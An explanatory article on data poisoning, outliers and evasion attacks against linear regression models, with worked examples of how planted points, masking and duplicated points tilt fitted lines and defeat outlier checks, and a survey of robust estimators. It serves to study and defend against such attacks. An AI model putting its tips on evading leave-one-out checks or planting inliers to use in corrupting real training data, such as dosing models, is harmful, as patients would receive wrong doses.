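# Poisoning, outlier and evasion attacks on regression models

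## Regression and the two points at which an attacker can intervene

Regression is a family of statistical methods for predicting a number from other information. A clinic may use it to estimate a suitable daily dose of a drug from a patient's age, weight and laboratory values, and an estate agent may use it to estimate the price of a house from its floor area and location. Statisticians call the known quantities features and the number to be predicted the response. Regression is one of the two common forms of supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from examples that include the correct answer. The other is classification, where the answer is one of a fixed set of categories, such as "spam" and "not spam".

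In linear regression, the most common version, the model multiplies each feature by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant, the intercept:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Fitting the model means choosing the weights w and the intercept b using examples whose response is already known. Each example has a residual, the observed response minus the model's prediction. If the model predicts 4 mg for a patient who needed 5 mg, the residual is 1 mg. Ordinary least squares (OLS) chooses the weights and intercept that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. Squaring keeps positive and negative errors from cancelling out. It also gives large residuals a disproportionate influence on the fit, since one residual of 10 mg adds as much to the sum as a hundred residuals of 1 mg.

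The mean squared error (MSE) is the sum of squared residuals divided by the number of points. A model can fit its training examples closely and still predict new cases badly, so analysts usually compute the MSE on a separate test set.

Five points with a single feature, (0,0), (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4), are enough to show how OLS works. With one feature, the OLS slope equals the sum of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) divided by the sum of (x − x̄)², where the bars denote averages. Both averages are 2 and both sums are 10, so the slope is 1. The intercept is ȳ minus the slope times x̄, which is 0. The OLS fit is therefore y = x, which passes through all five points and has an MSE of zero. By comparison, the flat line y = 2 leaves residuals of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which give a sum of squares of 10 and an MSE of 2. Unlike real data, these points contain no noise, so if someone tampers with them and the fitted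 line moves, the tampering must be the cause.

### Ridge and LASSO

OLS has a weakness that has nothing to do with attackers. When there are more features than examples, or when two features are nearly copies of each other, small changes in the data can produce large changes in the weights. The usual remedy is a penalty on the size of the weights. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, which they present as the first systematic study of poisoning against linear regression, write the common linear methods as a single loss:

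L = MSE + λ Ω(w)

Here the MSE is computed on the training data, Ω measures how large the weights are, and λ sets how much that size counts. The method is OLS when Ω is zero. Ridge regression sets Ω to half the sum of the squared weights. LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) sets it to the sum of their absolute values, and the elastic net mixes the two.

Hoerl and Kennard proposed ridge regression in 1970, and Tibshirani proposed LASSO in a 1996 paper. Ridge shrinks the weights towards zero, whereas LASSO can set some of them to exactly zero and so drop features from the model. The five points show this difference. Penn State's course notes, *Regression Shrinkage Methods*, add the penalty to the plain sum of squared residuals and leave the intercept unpenalised, so λ is on a different scale from the one in the formula above. Under that convention, the ridge slope for the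 five points is 10/(10 + λ), and the LASSO slope is 1 − λ/20 until it reaches zero. With λ = 10, both methods give the line y = 0.5x + 1. With λ = 20, the ridge slope is a third, while the LASSO slope is zero and the model predicts 2 for everybody.

Both penalised lines miss points that OLS fit exactly. Analysts accept this bias because the weights then vary less from one sample to the next, which can lower the error on new data. They often choose λ by cross-validation, fitting on part of the data and comparing candidate values on the rest. Hoerl and Kennard were concerned with unstable estimates rather than adversaries, and a penalty that makes a model less sensitive to noise may not protect it from an attacker who deliberately picks the worst possible points.

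### Fitting and deployment

Regression modelling has two phases. In the fitting phase, which machine-learning researchers call training, an algorithm takes examples with known responses and returns a set of weights. In the deployment phase, the weights stay fixed and the model predicts the responses for new inputs. Many organisations refit their models regularly as new data come in, so the phases alternate.

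Poisoning attacks take place during training, and evasion attacks take place afterwards, when the attacker modifies an input to the finished model to change its prediction. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the stage of learning as one of its main criteria for classifying attacks. Its category of poisoning is broad enough to include direct tampering with the model's parameters or training code. The narrower sense of poisoning, deliberately corrupting training data to change the fitted model, matters most for regression.

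*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces attacks on machine learning to work on spam filters in 2004, in which researchers got spam past linear classifiers by changing a few words. It credits a 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues with sorting attacks by whether they happen during training or at test time. Older work called attackers "causative" if they could manipulate both training and test data, and "exploratory" if they could manipulate only test data. Nearly all of this early work concerned classifiers. NIST treats control of training data and control of test data as separate capabilities, which suits regression better because a poisoner who has shifted the fitted line need not change any input afterwards.

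Drug dosing offers an example of poisoning. Jagielski and colleagues describe a form of personalised medicine, envisaged but not yet routine when they wrote, in which doctors adjust treatment using measurements crowdsourced from many participants. An attacker who controls a few of the participating devices submits false sensor readings. The model is then trained on data that includes these readings and used to set treatment for a large number of patients.

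As an example of evasion, suppose a hospital has a sound dosing model that adds 0.05 mg for every kilogram of body weight. Someone changes one patient's recorded weight from 70 kg to 90 kg. The model now recommends 1 mg too much for that patient, but it has not been altered and still recommends the right dose for the next one.

The poisoner has to act only once, and he harms people whose records he never saw for as long as the corrupted model stays in use. The evader has to act again for every prediction he wants to change. But the evader knows what he is attacking insofar as the model stays fixed, while the poisoner has to anticipate how adding his data to a mostly legitimate training set will change the fitted model.

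### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

Calling a model "robust to poisoning" means little without specifying the attacker. Biggio and Roli describe an attacker by three attributes, and Jagielski and colleagues adapt this scheme to regression.

An attacker may want to damage a model's predictions in general or change particular ones. Security researchers call the first kind of attack an availability attack because it makes the system useless to its legitimate users, as when the dosing model becomes so inaccurate that the clinic has to abandon it. An integrity attack leaves most predictions alone and corrupts chosen ones, such as the doses of patients over eighty. Vassilev and colleagues observe that availability poisoning usually shows up in routine performance metrics, but they call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". In regression, the difficulty is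 that wrong doses for a handful of patients barely change the average error over thousands. Jagielski and colleagues nonetheless test only availability attacks and leave integrity attacks to future work, so we can learn more from their results about general damage than about the attack a careful adversary might prefer.

Evasion is almost always an integrity attack. Biggio and Roli's summary table has no entry for availability attacks through test data. NIST has since listed one, the energy-latency attack, which increases the computing time and energy that a neural network needs. Such an attack can do little against a linear formula with a dozen multiplications. The evader of a regression model wants a prediction that is too high, too low or close to a value he chooses.

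In Biggio and Roli's scheme, an attacker may know up to four things: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm (including the loss it minimises) and the fitted parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. Researchers make this strong assumption to learn how bad the damage could get. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Biggio and Roli point out that complete ignorance is unrealistic even in the black-box case. For example, anyone attacking a dosing model can guess that it uses age and weight.

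Authors define these labels differently. The "black-box" attacker of Jagielski and colleagues knows the features and the learning algorithm and lacks only the training data and the fitted weights. The attacker collects substitute data from a similar source, fits a model to it, designs the poison against that model and hopes the poison works on the target model too. NIST would call this attacker gray-box. Results for this attacker are therefore weaker evidence about outsiders than the term "black-box" suggests.

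An attacker's capability is how much they may change, and where. For poisoning, the central quantity is the number of planted points. If an attacker adds p points to n clean ones, the poisoning rate is the planted share of the whole training set, ε = p/(n + p). Some authors also report the ratio p/n, which is always larger. Adding 25 false records to 100 honest ones gives a ratio of 25% but a poisoning rate of 20%. Jagielski and colleagues print the rate as n/N, where N is the total, evidently a slip for p/N. They note that earlier work rarely considers rates above 20%, on the grounds that an attacker who feeds data into a crowdsourcing scheme can realistically control only a small fraction of the data.

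The strength of a poisoning attack depends on which fields the attacker can set as well as how many points they can plant. Some attackers set both the features and the response of a planted point. Others can set the features but not the response, as when a laboratory measures it independently; NIST calls this restriction a label limit. Attackers may also be limited to a range of values. Jagielski and colleagues scale every feature and response to lie between 0 and 1 and confine the planted points to the same interval, which rules out absurd values such as a body weight of nine tonnes. Some attackers can modify existing records as well as add new ones, and a guarantee against added records does not automatically cover modified ones.

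For evasion, the corresponding limit is the perturbation budget δ, the largest change the attacker may make to one input. A norm measures this change by combining the changes to individual features into a single size. If an attacker shifts one scaled feature by 0.3 and another by 0.4, the ℓ∞ norm counts only the larger shift and gives 0.4. The ℓ₂ norm gives the straight-line distance, 0.5, and the ℓ₁ norm adds the shifts to give 0.7. A budget therefore has meaning only when its norm is stated. Biggio and Roli add lower and upper bounds on each feature, and an analyst can mark a feature as unchangeable by setting both bounds to its true value. For example, a patient might misreport his weight but not a blood test that the hospital runs.

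Features may also depend on one another. Vassilev and colleagues report that in cybersecurity, attack methods borrowed from image recognition often ignore such dependencies and so produce inputs that could not exist. Changing the weight in a medical record without changing the body mass index would also produce such an input.

Biggio and Roli combine the three attributes in one optimisation problem. The attacker starts with some data D and looks for the altered version D′ that solves

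maximise A(D′, θ) over all D′ in Φ(D)

The function A scores how well an alteration serves the attacker's goal, θ is what the attacker knows, and Φ(D) is the set of alterations he can make. The same formula covers evasion and poisoning, but poisoning takes much more work. The attacker can score an evasion attempt by running the altered input through a fixed model, while scoring a set of planted points requires him to work out what model they would produce, which means solving one optimisation problem inside another.

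Since the answer depends on Φ, Biggio and Roli recommend testing a model at many attack strengths and plotting its performance against them. A model that is more accurate than another on clean data may deteriorate faster as the attack gets stronger, and a test at a single strength can hide this.

### When the output is a number

Most of these definitions come from work on classifiers, and some need adjusting for regression. Biggio and Roli measure an evasion attempt by how far the model's score for a wrong class exceeds its score for the right one, and NIST also describes evasion as changing an input's class. A regression model has no classes. A classifier's predicted class stays the same until the input crosses a decision boundary, whereas a linear regression's prediction moves with any change to a feature with a nonzero weight, unless another change offsets it. Researchers studying evasion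 in regression must therefore decide how large an error counts as a success, and the right threshold depends on what is being predicted, such as house prices or drug doses.

Regression also gives the poisoner more freedom, because he can give a planted point any response in the permitted range, whereas he can label an email planted against a two-class spam filter only "spam" or "not spam". Earlier optimisation methods for poisoning classifiers fixed the label at the start and adjusted only the features. Jagielski and colleagues found that, in regression, optimising the response together with the features makes the attack considerably stronger. A continuous response also helps him hide the attack, since a dose recorded as 5.4 mg when the truth was 5 mg could easily be a measurement error.

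The harm from an attack on a regression model is a matter of degree. Jagielski and colleagues measure an attack's success by how much it raises the MSE on test data, compared with a model fitted without the poison. In their experiment on Warfarin, a blood thinner, they also report the percentage change in patients' doses. Both figures are useful because models with the same MSE can do different amounts of harm. Suppose a dosing model has an MSE of 1 (in squared milligrams) over 100 patients. Every patient's dose may be off by 1 mg, or 99 doses may be exactly right and one off by 10 mg. For many drugs, only the second case would put anyone in hospital.

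## Outliers, contamination and poisoned points

A training record that stands out from the rest may come from an unusual patient, a typing mistake or an attacker. OLS uses only the recorded values, so it fits all three the same way. Telling them apart requires separate terms for where a point lies and how it originated.

An outlier is a point far from the pattern of the rest of the data, whatever its cause. In regression, a point can be far away in its response, its features or both. A response outlier has a response far from the value predicted from the other points. A leverage point has unusual features, so it can pull the fitted line strongly towards itself. An inlier lies within the range and pattern of the clean data.

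Suppose a clinic's patients weigh between 50 and 100 kg and need about 0.05 mg of a drug per kilogram, give or take 0.5 mg. A 60 kg patient on 9 mg is a response outlier, since the expected dose at that weight is about 3 mg. A 180 kg patient on 9 mg is a leverage point because his weight is far outside the usual range, although his dose fits the pattern exactly. With several features, a leverage point need not be extreme in any one of them. A weight of 100 kg and a height of 150 cm may each be common in a clinic where no other patient has both.

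### Position and origin

"Outlier" describes a point's position, while "poisoned" describes its origin. Four records from the same clinic show that neither settles the other.

The record of the 180 kg patient on 9 mg is genuine but extreme. Deleting it would be a mistake, because it is the clinic's only evidence about very heavy people. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents an estimator that relies on points with large feature values, which robust methods usually trim. It works only if the features are trustworthy, because it exploits the smaller effect that a wrong response has on the slope when the feature values are large.

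In another record, a clerk has typed 40 mg instead of 4 mg. This point is an outlier and contaminates the data, but no attacker was involved. A third record, sent in by an attacker, describes a 180 kg patient on 1 mg, and is both an outlier and poisoned. The attacker has also sent in a record of a 95 kg patient on 4.3 mg, where the pattern predicts 4.75 mg. Many genuine records deviate by that much, so this one is an inlier, even though it is poisoned. It has almost no effect on its own, but fifty such records, all with slightly low doses for heavier patients, would lower the recommended dose for all patients of that size. Later sections cover attacks that work this way.

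A perfect outlier detector would therefore flag the honest patient but not the planted inlier. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2021) quotes a remark by the statistician Peter Huber that bears on the false alarm about the patient. He wrote that when the data contain a sizable minority group, the statistician's task is "not to suppress them, but to disentangle them".

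Much of the literature uses the words differently. Gómez and Neto (2023), in *Outlier detection in regression*, define outliers as erroneous data points but list "exceptional phenomena" among their causes, which groups the clerk's mistake with the patient who really is heavy. The survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) defines "inliers" as points from the distribution of interest and "outliers" as all other points. The definition affects what a guarantee covers. A theorem that tolerates 10% outliers in the survey's sense also covers planted points that look ordinary, but a procedure that removes visibly odd points does not protect against them.

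### The effect of one added point

For OLS, a short calculation gives the exact damage from a single added point. Write a point's features as a vector x with a leading 1, so that the intercept counts as one of the parameters. Stack the vectors of the n clean points as the rows of a matrix X, and let y hold their responses. The clean OLS parameters θ satisfy the normal equations, the condition for the smallest sum of squares:

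XᵀXθ = Xᵀy

Now add one point whose response is xᵀθ + e. The number e is its deviation from the clean fit. If the parameters move by Δ, the new normal equations are

(XᵀX + xxᵀ)(θ + Δ) = Xᵀy + x(xᵀθ + e)

Subtracting the clean equations and cancelling the common term leaves XᵀXΔ = x(e − xᵀΔ). The bracket is the added point's residual after the refit; call it r. Then Δ = (XᵀX)⁻¹x·r. Multiplying both sides by xᵀ gives xᵀΔ = hr, where h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x. So r = e − hr, which means r = e/(1 + h), and therefore

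Δ = (XᵀX)⁻¹x · e/(1 + h)

The quantity h measures the leverage of the new position relative to the clean data. With one feature it equals 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², so it grows with the square of the distance from the mean. Textbooks usually compute leverage with the point already in the dataset, which gives h/(1 + h) and cannot exceed 1.

The same algebra gives the harm to predictions. The MSE on the clean training points rises by

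e²h / (n(1 + h)²)

A point with e = 0 does no damage, however high its leverage. Adding (10,10) to the five points on the line y = x does not change the fit, just as including the honest 180 kg patient does not. The effect of a deviation also depends on where it occurs.

Suppose an attacker adds the point (4, 0) to the five clean points. Then h is 1/5 + 4/10 = 0.6, and e is −4 because the clean line predicts 4. The vector (XᵀX)⁻¹x is (−0.2, 0.2), with the intercept's entry first. Multiplying it by e/(1 + h) = −4/1.6 = −2.5 gives a shift of (0.5, −0.5), so the fit moves from y = x to y = 0.5 + 0.5x, which has half the slope. The residuals of the clean points become −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and their MSE rises from 0 to 0.75. The poisoning rate is 1/6, or about 17%.

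The same deviation has less effect at the centre of the data. The point (2,−2) also lies 4 below the line, but h is only 0.2 there. The point lowers the line by 2/3, leaves the slope at 1 and raises the MSE to 0.44.

More leverage is not always worse for the victim, though. For a fixed deviation, h/(1 + h)² peaks at h = 1 and then falls, because the line needs only a slight tilt to approach a very distant point. Remote positions help the attacker mainly because they allow larger deviations. For example, a response of 0 lies 4 below the line y = x at x = 4, and 10 below it at x = 10.

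### Masking

Adding (10,0) instead of (4,0) shows a further advantage of leverage. Here e = −10 and h = 6.6, and the fit becomes roughly y = 1.84 − 0.05x, so the slope has changed sign. The MSE on the clean points is about 2.3, which is worse than the 2.0 from predicting their average for every point.

An analyst who assumes the planted point has the largest residual will pick the wrong point. The planted point's residual is −10/7.6, about 1.3 in size, while the clean point (4,4) now has the largest residual, about 2.4. Deleting (4,4) and refitting lowers the slope further, to about −0.08.

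Masking occurs when an outlier pulls the fit so close to itself that its own residual looks ordinary. The formula r = e/(1 + h) gives the residual r that remains from a deviation e. With the planted point at (4,0), the residual is 2.5, or 1/1.6 of the deviation of 4, and is still the largest in the dataset. At (10,0), the residual is less than a seventh of the deviation. Swamping is the related effect in which honest points come to look like outliers.

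Two standard checks catch (10,0). One uses only leverage. The textbook leverages sum to the number of parameters, which is 2 here, so they average 0.33 over six points. A common rule flags any point with more than twice the average leverage, or 0.67, and the planted point has 0.87. But a legitimate point at (10,10) would have the same leverage, and (4,0) passes at 0.38.

The other check omits each point in turn, refits the model and measures how far the omitted point lies from the new line. Omitting (10,0) restores y = x, and the point lies 10 from that line, compared with about 2.9 for (4,4) when it is omitted. An attacker can defeat this check by planting the point twice. When one copy is omitted, the other still affects the fit, so the omitted copy lies only 1.3 from the line, while the legitimate point (4,4) lies about 3.0 away when omitted. Searching for pairs or larger groups is possible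 in principle, but the number of groups grows very quickly with the size of the dataset.

### Contamination models

Testing points one by one gives little information about what a group of corrupted points can do. To prove results about groups, statisticians first choose a contamination model, which specifies which parts of the data may be corrupt and what the corruption may depend on. These models apply whether or not the corruption is deliberate. In *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression*, for example, Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues (2019) treat the extreme values of genuine but very noisy measurements as if an adversary had inserted them. Below, ε is the share of the training set that is corrupted, from any cause.

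**Huber's random mixture**, from 1964, draws every record independently from

(1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the clean distribution of features and responses together and Q is any other distribution. Each record is corrupt with probability ε, and a corrupt record can have any features and any response. Q may be malicious, but the corrupt records cannot react to the clean ones or coordinate with each other. The model suits a faulty device that garbles a share of the forms passing through it, or many fraudsters who act separately.

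The number of corrupt records is random in this model. With 100 records and ε = 0.1, the average is 10, but 15 would not be unusual. Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, point out that corrupt records occasionally form a majority, so the worst-case average error of every estimator is infinite when the quantity to be estimated is unbounded. Guarantees under Huber's model therefore usually hold "with high probability", or else the theorist fixes the number of corrupt records in advance.

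**Oblivious response corruption** leaves the features clean. Suggala and colleagues write each response as

yᵢ = xᵢᵀw + noiseᵢ + bᵢ

where w holds the true weights, the corruption bᵢ is zero for all but a share ε of the points, and the bᵢ are independent of both the features and the noise. The attacker may add enormous amounts but has to choose them blindly. Such corruption is so weak that their estimator recovers w from large samples even when nearly all the responses are corrupt. They give click fraud and ratings fraud as applications. That fits a bot that rates products at random. A seller who marks down his competitors' products is using the features to choose his targets, and the model does not describe him.

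**Adaptive response corruption** also leaves the features clean but lets the false response depend on them. In the version that Diakonikolas and colleagues study, a patient with features x has a genuine response with probability 1 − ε and otherwise one from an arbitrary distribution Qₓ that can depend on x. For example, an attacker who has compromised one of a hospital's laboratory machines receives a random share of the samples, reads each patient's details and reports whatever dose level suits him. In a stronger variant, he also chooses which patients' results to falsify, subject only to an average rate of ε, so he could falsify results only for patients over 90 kg.

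**Strong contamination** removes nearly all the restrictions. If S is the clean dataset, Pensia and colleagues let the attacker hand over any dataset T that satisfies

|T| = |S| and |T ∩ S| ≥ (1 − ε)|S|

The adversary sees all the data and can replace the features and responses in any share ε of the records with arbitrary values. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) also assumes that the adversary knows the true model and the learning algorithm. In practice, such an adversary would be an insider or intruder with write access to the training database.

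Replacing a record is more harmful than adding one because it also destroys honest evidence. If the attacker overwrites (4,4) with (4,0) in the running example, the OLS fit is y = 0.8 + 0.2x, and its MSE on the five original points is 1.92. Adding the same point gave 0.75. (The rates differ slightly, at 20% and 17%.)

### Which model is stronger

Diakonikolas and colleagues call one model weaker than another if the other allows every distribution it does. By this definition, oblivious response corruption, in its random form, is weaker than adaptive response corruption at a uniform rate, which is in turn weaker than Huber's mixture. Adaptive response corruption can react to the features, but Q can imitate the laboratory attacker by drawing the features from the clean distribution and then picking a response to match.

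The order fails once the attacker chooses which responses to falsify, because neither his model nor Huber's mixture then contains the other. He can falsify most of the honest responses among heavy patients, whereas Huber's mixture always keeps a share 1 − ε of the clean distribution everywhere. But he cannot add 180 kg patients, as Huber's mixture can. Both models are special cases of total-variation contamination, in which the data may follow any distribution that changes the probability of every event by at most ε. According to *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024), strong contamination captures this broader model too.

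These distinctions affect what more data can achieve. When ε is a small constant and responses are corrupted at a uniform rate, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that some estimator's error shrinks to zero as the data grow, but they also give evidence that no fast algorithm can achieve this. If the attacker picks the patients, or controls the features as in Huber's mixture, more data cannot reduce the error below a floor proportional to ε.

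The usual poisoning attacker does not exactly fit any of the four models, because he can add records but cannot change existing ones. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) defines a suitable adversary, who inspects the clean points and then adds the remaining fraction ε of the data. A white-box poisoner is an adversary of this type. The "black-box" attacker of Jagielski and colleagues, who designs his points using substitute data, is closer to what Bateni and Dalalyan call oblivious contamination. He can coordinate the planted points with one another but not with the clean ones.

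*RobustLDS* (Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi, 2026) studies a mixed case in which a system is observed over time. The adversary must choose which moments to corrupt without seeing the data, but may then tailor the false values to the clean readings. An attacker who hacks a fixed handful of sensors and later learns what the others report is in a similar position.

Two papers reach different conclusions about how much an attacker gains from seeing the data first. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) argues that adversaries who see the data and those who don't are equivalent across several kinds of corruption, including label-only and add-only attacks. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) finds sharp separations between the two when the task is to test a mean. The results are compatible because the equivalence lets the defender collect a larger sample,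 while the separation concerns how large a sample the defender needs. Neither result is much help to a clinic that runs OLS on a fixed dataset. The equivalence is about what a suitably chosen procedure can achieve, and an attacker who knows where the clean points lie can still use the update formula to find the most damaging place to add a point.

### The breakdown point

The classical summary of an estimator's robustness is its breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted points that can move the estimate arbitrarily far. If the breakdown point is 10%, the estimate stays within some bound as long as less than a tenth of the data is corrupted.

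OLS has a breakdown point of essentially zero, as Gómez and Neto note, and the update formula shows why. If the added point stays at x = 4 while its response falls without limit, h stays at 0.6 and the slope moves by e/8, so a response of −796 turns a slope of 1 into −99. A single point can do this in a dataset of any size if the attacker can make its response extreme enough. Some estimators in the next section reach a breakdown point of 50%, which is the usual ceiling because a corrupt majority could be indistinguishable from clean data.

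Definitions of the breakdown point vary. Suggala and colleagues define it as the largest corrupt fraction at which the estimator still recovers the true weights with small error in large samples, and they claim a value approaching 100%. This is consistent with the 50% ceiling because their attacker is oblivious and can corrupt only the responses.

The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong, so it doesn't measure smaller errors. Suppose honest doses follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 mg and a standard deviation of 1 mg, and the clinic estimates the typical dose by the median, whose breakdown point is 50%. An attacker who supplies 20% of the records, all of them high, moves the median to the 62.5th percentile of the honest doses, about 5.3 mg. Every patient's starting dose is then 6% too high, even though the share of bad records is well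 below the breakdown point. Extreme values would not help the attacker, because records of 5.5 mg shift the median as far as records of 5,000 mg and look like inliers.

The breakdown point can also be too pessimistic. An attacker held to a fixed range of values, as in the experiments of Jagielski and colleagues, cannot make a response arbitrarily large, so OLS's breakdown point of zero overstates the damage he can do. Bateni and Dalalyan give an example from outside regression, estimating the average of vectors of proportions that add up to 1, such as vote shares. The sample mean has the worst possible breakdown point on unbounded data, but here its worst-case error shrinks at the best possible rate, even against an adversary who sees the data. They observe that breakdown points suit gross outliers, and that more recent work instead measures an estimator's error as a function of ε. That function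 is more informative when an attacker wants doses to be somewhat wrong for a long time.

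## Robust regression by changing the loss or trimming the data

Statisticians have two main remedies for the sensitivity of OLS to large residuals. They can replace the squared loss with one that grows more slowly, or keep the squared loss and trim the worst-fitting points from the sum. Both remedies are decades older than the study of poisoning. TRIM, a defence described in a later section, is a version of trimming.

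### Losses that grow more slowly

Least absolute deviations (LAD) minimises the sum of the absolute residuals,

|r₁| + |r₂| + … + |r_N|

where N is the total number of points, planted ones included. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, traces the method to Edgeworth, who in 1887 improved on a proposal by Boscovich. With no features, OLS reduces to the mean of the responses and LAD to their median.

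Adding (4,0) to the five clean points on y = x moved OLS to y = 0.5 + 0.5x, but LAD stays at y = x. That line has a total absolute error of 4, all from the planted point. No line can do better, because (4,4) and (4,0) have the same x-value and any line's errors at those two points add up to at least 4. Only y = x achieves this minimum, since any other line misses at least one of the other four points. The same argument holds if the planted response is −796, the value that gave OLS a slope of −99.

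Huber (1964), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, proposed a compromise between the mean and the median for the simpler task of estimating one typical value. He extended it to regression in 1973. His loss is

ρ(r) = r²/2 when |r| ≤ k

ρ(r) = k|r| − k²/2 when |r| > k

so small residuals count as in OLS and large ones as in LAD. Rousseeuw gives about 1.5 as the usual value of k. The unit is the standard deviation of the noise, which the analyst has to estimate along with the weights, since otherwise the fit would depend on whether the doses were in milligrams or micrograms. When the noise follows a bell curve, Huber's method makes better use of the data than LAD.

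All three methods balance the points against each other in the same way. If xᵢ is a point's feature vector with a leading 1, the best fit satisfies

ψ(r₁)x₁ + ψ(r₂)x₂ + … + ψ(r_N)x_N = 0

where ψ(r) is the slope of the loss at r. For OLS, ψ(r) is proportional to the residual and has no limit. For LAD it is the residual's sign (or anything from −1 to 1 if the residual is zero). For Huber's loss it is min(k, max(r, −k)), which equals the residual up to a cap of k.

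With k = 1.5 in the example's units, adding (4,0) moves the Huber fit to y = 0.3 + 0.7x, which lies between the LAD and OLS lines. The planted point's residual is −3.1, well beyond k in magnitude, so lowering its response further does not change the fit.

### Why one point is still enough

If the planted point is (10,0) instead, the total absolute error of y = x is 10. The line through (10,0) and (2,2), which is y = 2.5 − 0.25x, has errors of 2.5, 1.25, 0, 1.25 and 2.5 at the clean points and 0 at the planted point. Its total is only 7.5, so LAD picks the wrong line.

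Rotating y = x about (2,2) shows why the position matters. If the slope falls by a small amount t, the errors at the clean points grow by 2t, t, 0, t and 2t, or 6t in total. The error at a planted point below the line shrinks by t times its horizontal distance from x = 2, which is 2t at x = 4 and 8t at x = 10. The rotation therefore reduces the total absolute error once the planted point is beyond x = 8. The LAD line then passes through the planted point however low it lies, and a response of −1,000 at x = 10 gives a slope of about −125.

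More clean data would push the threshold further out, but an attacker who can choose any feature value can always go beyond it. The breakdown point of LAD is therefore zero, the same as for OLS, and Rousseeuw notes that Huber's method does no better. Both methods fail because each point contributes ψ(r) multiplied by x to the balance equation, and their losses limit ψ(r) but not x.

Huber's method does slightly worse than OLS here. It fits the six points with y = 1.82 − 0.08x, while the OLS slope is −0.05. The planted point's residual is only about 1.0, so that point keeps its full influence, while Huber's method caps the influence of the clean points (0,0) and (4,4).

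LAD and Huber's loss are both convex. A convex function is bowl-shaped, with no separate hollows to trap an optimiser, so software finds the best fit reliably. But a convex loss that penalises errors in both directions never levels off as errors grow, so shifting the line towards a sufficiently distant point can always reduce the total loss. The classical conclusion is that corrupting the features and response of one record can have an unbounded effect on either estimator. Pensia and colleagues call this conclusion pessimistic and note that it assumes the analyst fits every point, when a grossly outlying one might be easy to flag beforehand.

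An attacker who must keep feature values within a fixed range is also much weaker against LAD. Suppose the honest points are numerous and noise-free, their single feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the attacker puts all his points at 1. For each unit of change in slope, rotating the line about a position c raises the absolute error of an honest point by (c² + (1 − c)²)/2 on average and lowers that of each planted point by 1 − c. The ratio of the increase to the reduction is lowest near c = 0.29, where it is 0.41. LAD therefore keeps exactly the honest line until the planted points number 41% of the honest ones, a poisoning rate of 29%. With noisy data, smaller shares would move the line somewhat.

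Statisticians tried to repair the convex methods by giving less weight to points with unusual features. According to Rousseeuw, the resulting generalised M-estimators have a breakdown point of at most 1/(d + 2) for a model with d features and an intercept. This limit is 33% for a line but under 5% for a dosing model with 20 features.

### Least median and least trimmed squares

These earlier methods replaced the square and kept the sum. Rousseeuw kept the square and replaced the sum with a median. Least median of squares (LMS) chooses the weights and intercept that solve

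minimise median(r₁², r₂², …, r_N²)

With one feature, this amounts to finding the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that covers half the points. The LMS line runs along its middle.

Least trimmed squares (LTS) sorts the squared residuals from smallest to largest and adds up only the first h:

minimise r²₍₁₎ + r²₍₂₎ + … + r²₍ₕ₎

The number h is called the coverage. The method is OLS when h = N and has its highest breakdown point when h is just over N/2.

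Both methods reach a breakdown point of 50% in large samples. If most points are honest, the honest line has moderate residuals at a majority of points, so its median squared residual stays moderate wherever the other points lie. A very different line can be close to the honest one only near where they cross, so it has large residuals at nearly all the honest points and a large median squared residual. Once a point is among the worst-fitting half, moving it further away has no more effect. A convex loss cannot level off in this way. In the running example, y = x fits five of six points exactly, so it is the LMS and LTS solution for both (4,0) and (10,0).

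Rousseeuw tested several regression methods on 30 good points scattered closely around y = x + 2, with x between 1 and 4, and a cluster of 20 bad points centred on (7,2). Ordinary least squares (OLS) gave a slope of −0.47 and an intercept of 5.62. Huber's method and two generalised M-estimators gave almost the same line as OLS. Least median of squares (LMS) gave a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 2.09, and it still fitted the good points when there were 24 bad points and 26 good ones.

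He also took 20 real measurements of wood density with five features and replaced four records with outliers that were hard to see by eye. The OLS residuals looked normal except at one record, which was not one of the outliers. The LMS residuals revealed all four outliers.

He advised running OLS and LMS side by side, trusting OLS if they agree, and otherwise examining the points with large LMS residuals. This suits gross errors, but planted inliers may shift both fits in the same direction, in which case agreement is poor evidence that the data are clean.

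This robustness reduces accuracy when the data are clean. LMS's error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as much data, whereas OLS needs four times as much. Gómez and Neto cite a recommendation by Rousseeuw and Van Driessen to replace LMS with LTS, partly because LTS is statistically more efficient. But Pitsoulis and Zioutas (2009), in *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares*, point out that LTS removes N − h points even if none is an outlier, and that the analyst has to fix h in advance without knowing how many bad points there are. They propose a fixed penalty for each deletion instead, so that the data determine how many points are removed. But setting the penalty requires an estimate of the noise level, which they take from LTS.

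### RANSAC

Random sample consensus (RANSAC), which Fischler and Bolles introduced in 1981, draws two points at random and counts how many of the N points lie within a chosen tolerance of the line through them. It repeats this many times, keeps the line with the highest count, and then fits OLS to only the points within tolerance of that line. With d features and an intercept, each draw takes d + 1 points instead of two.

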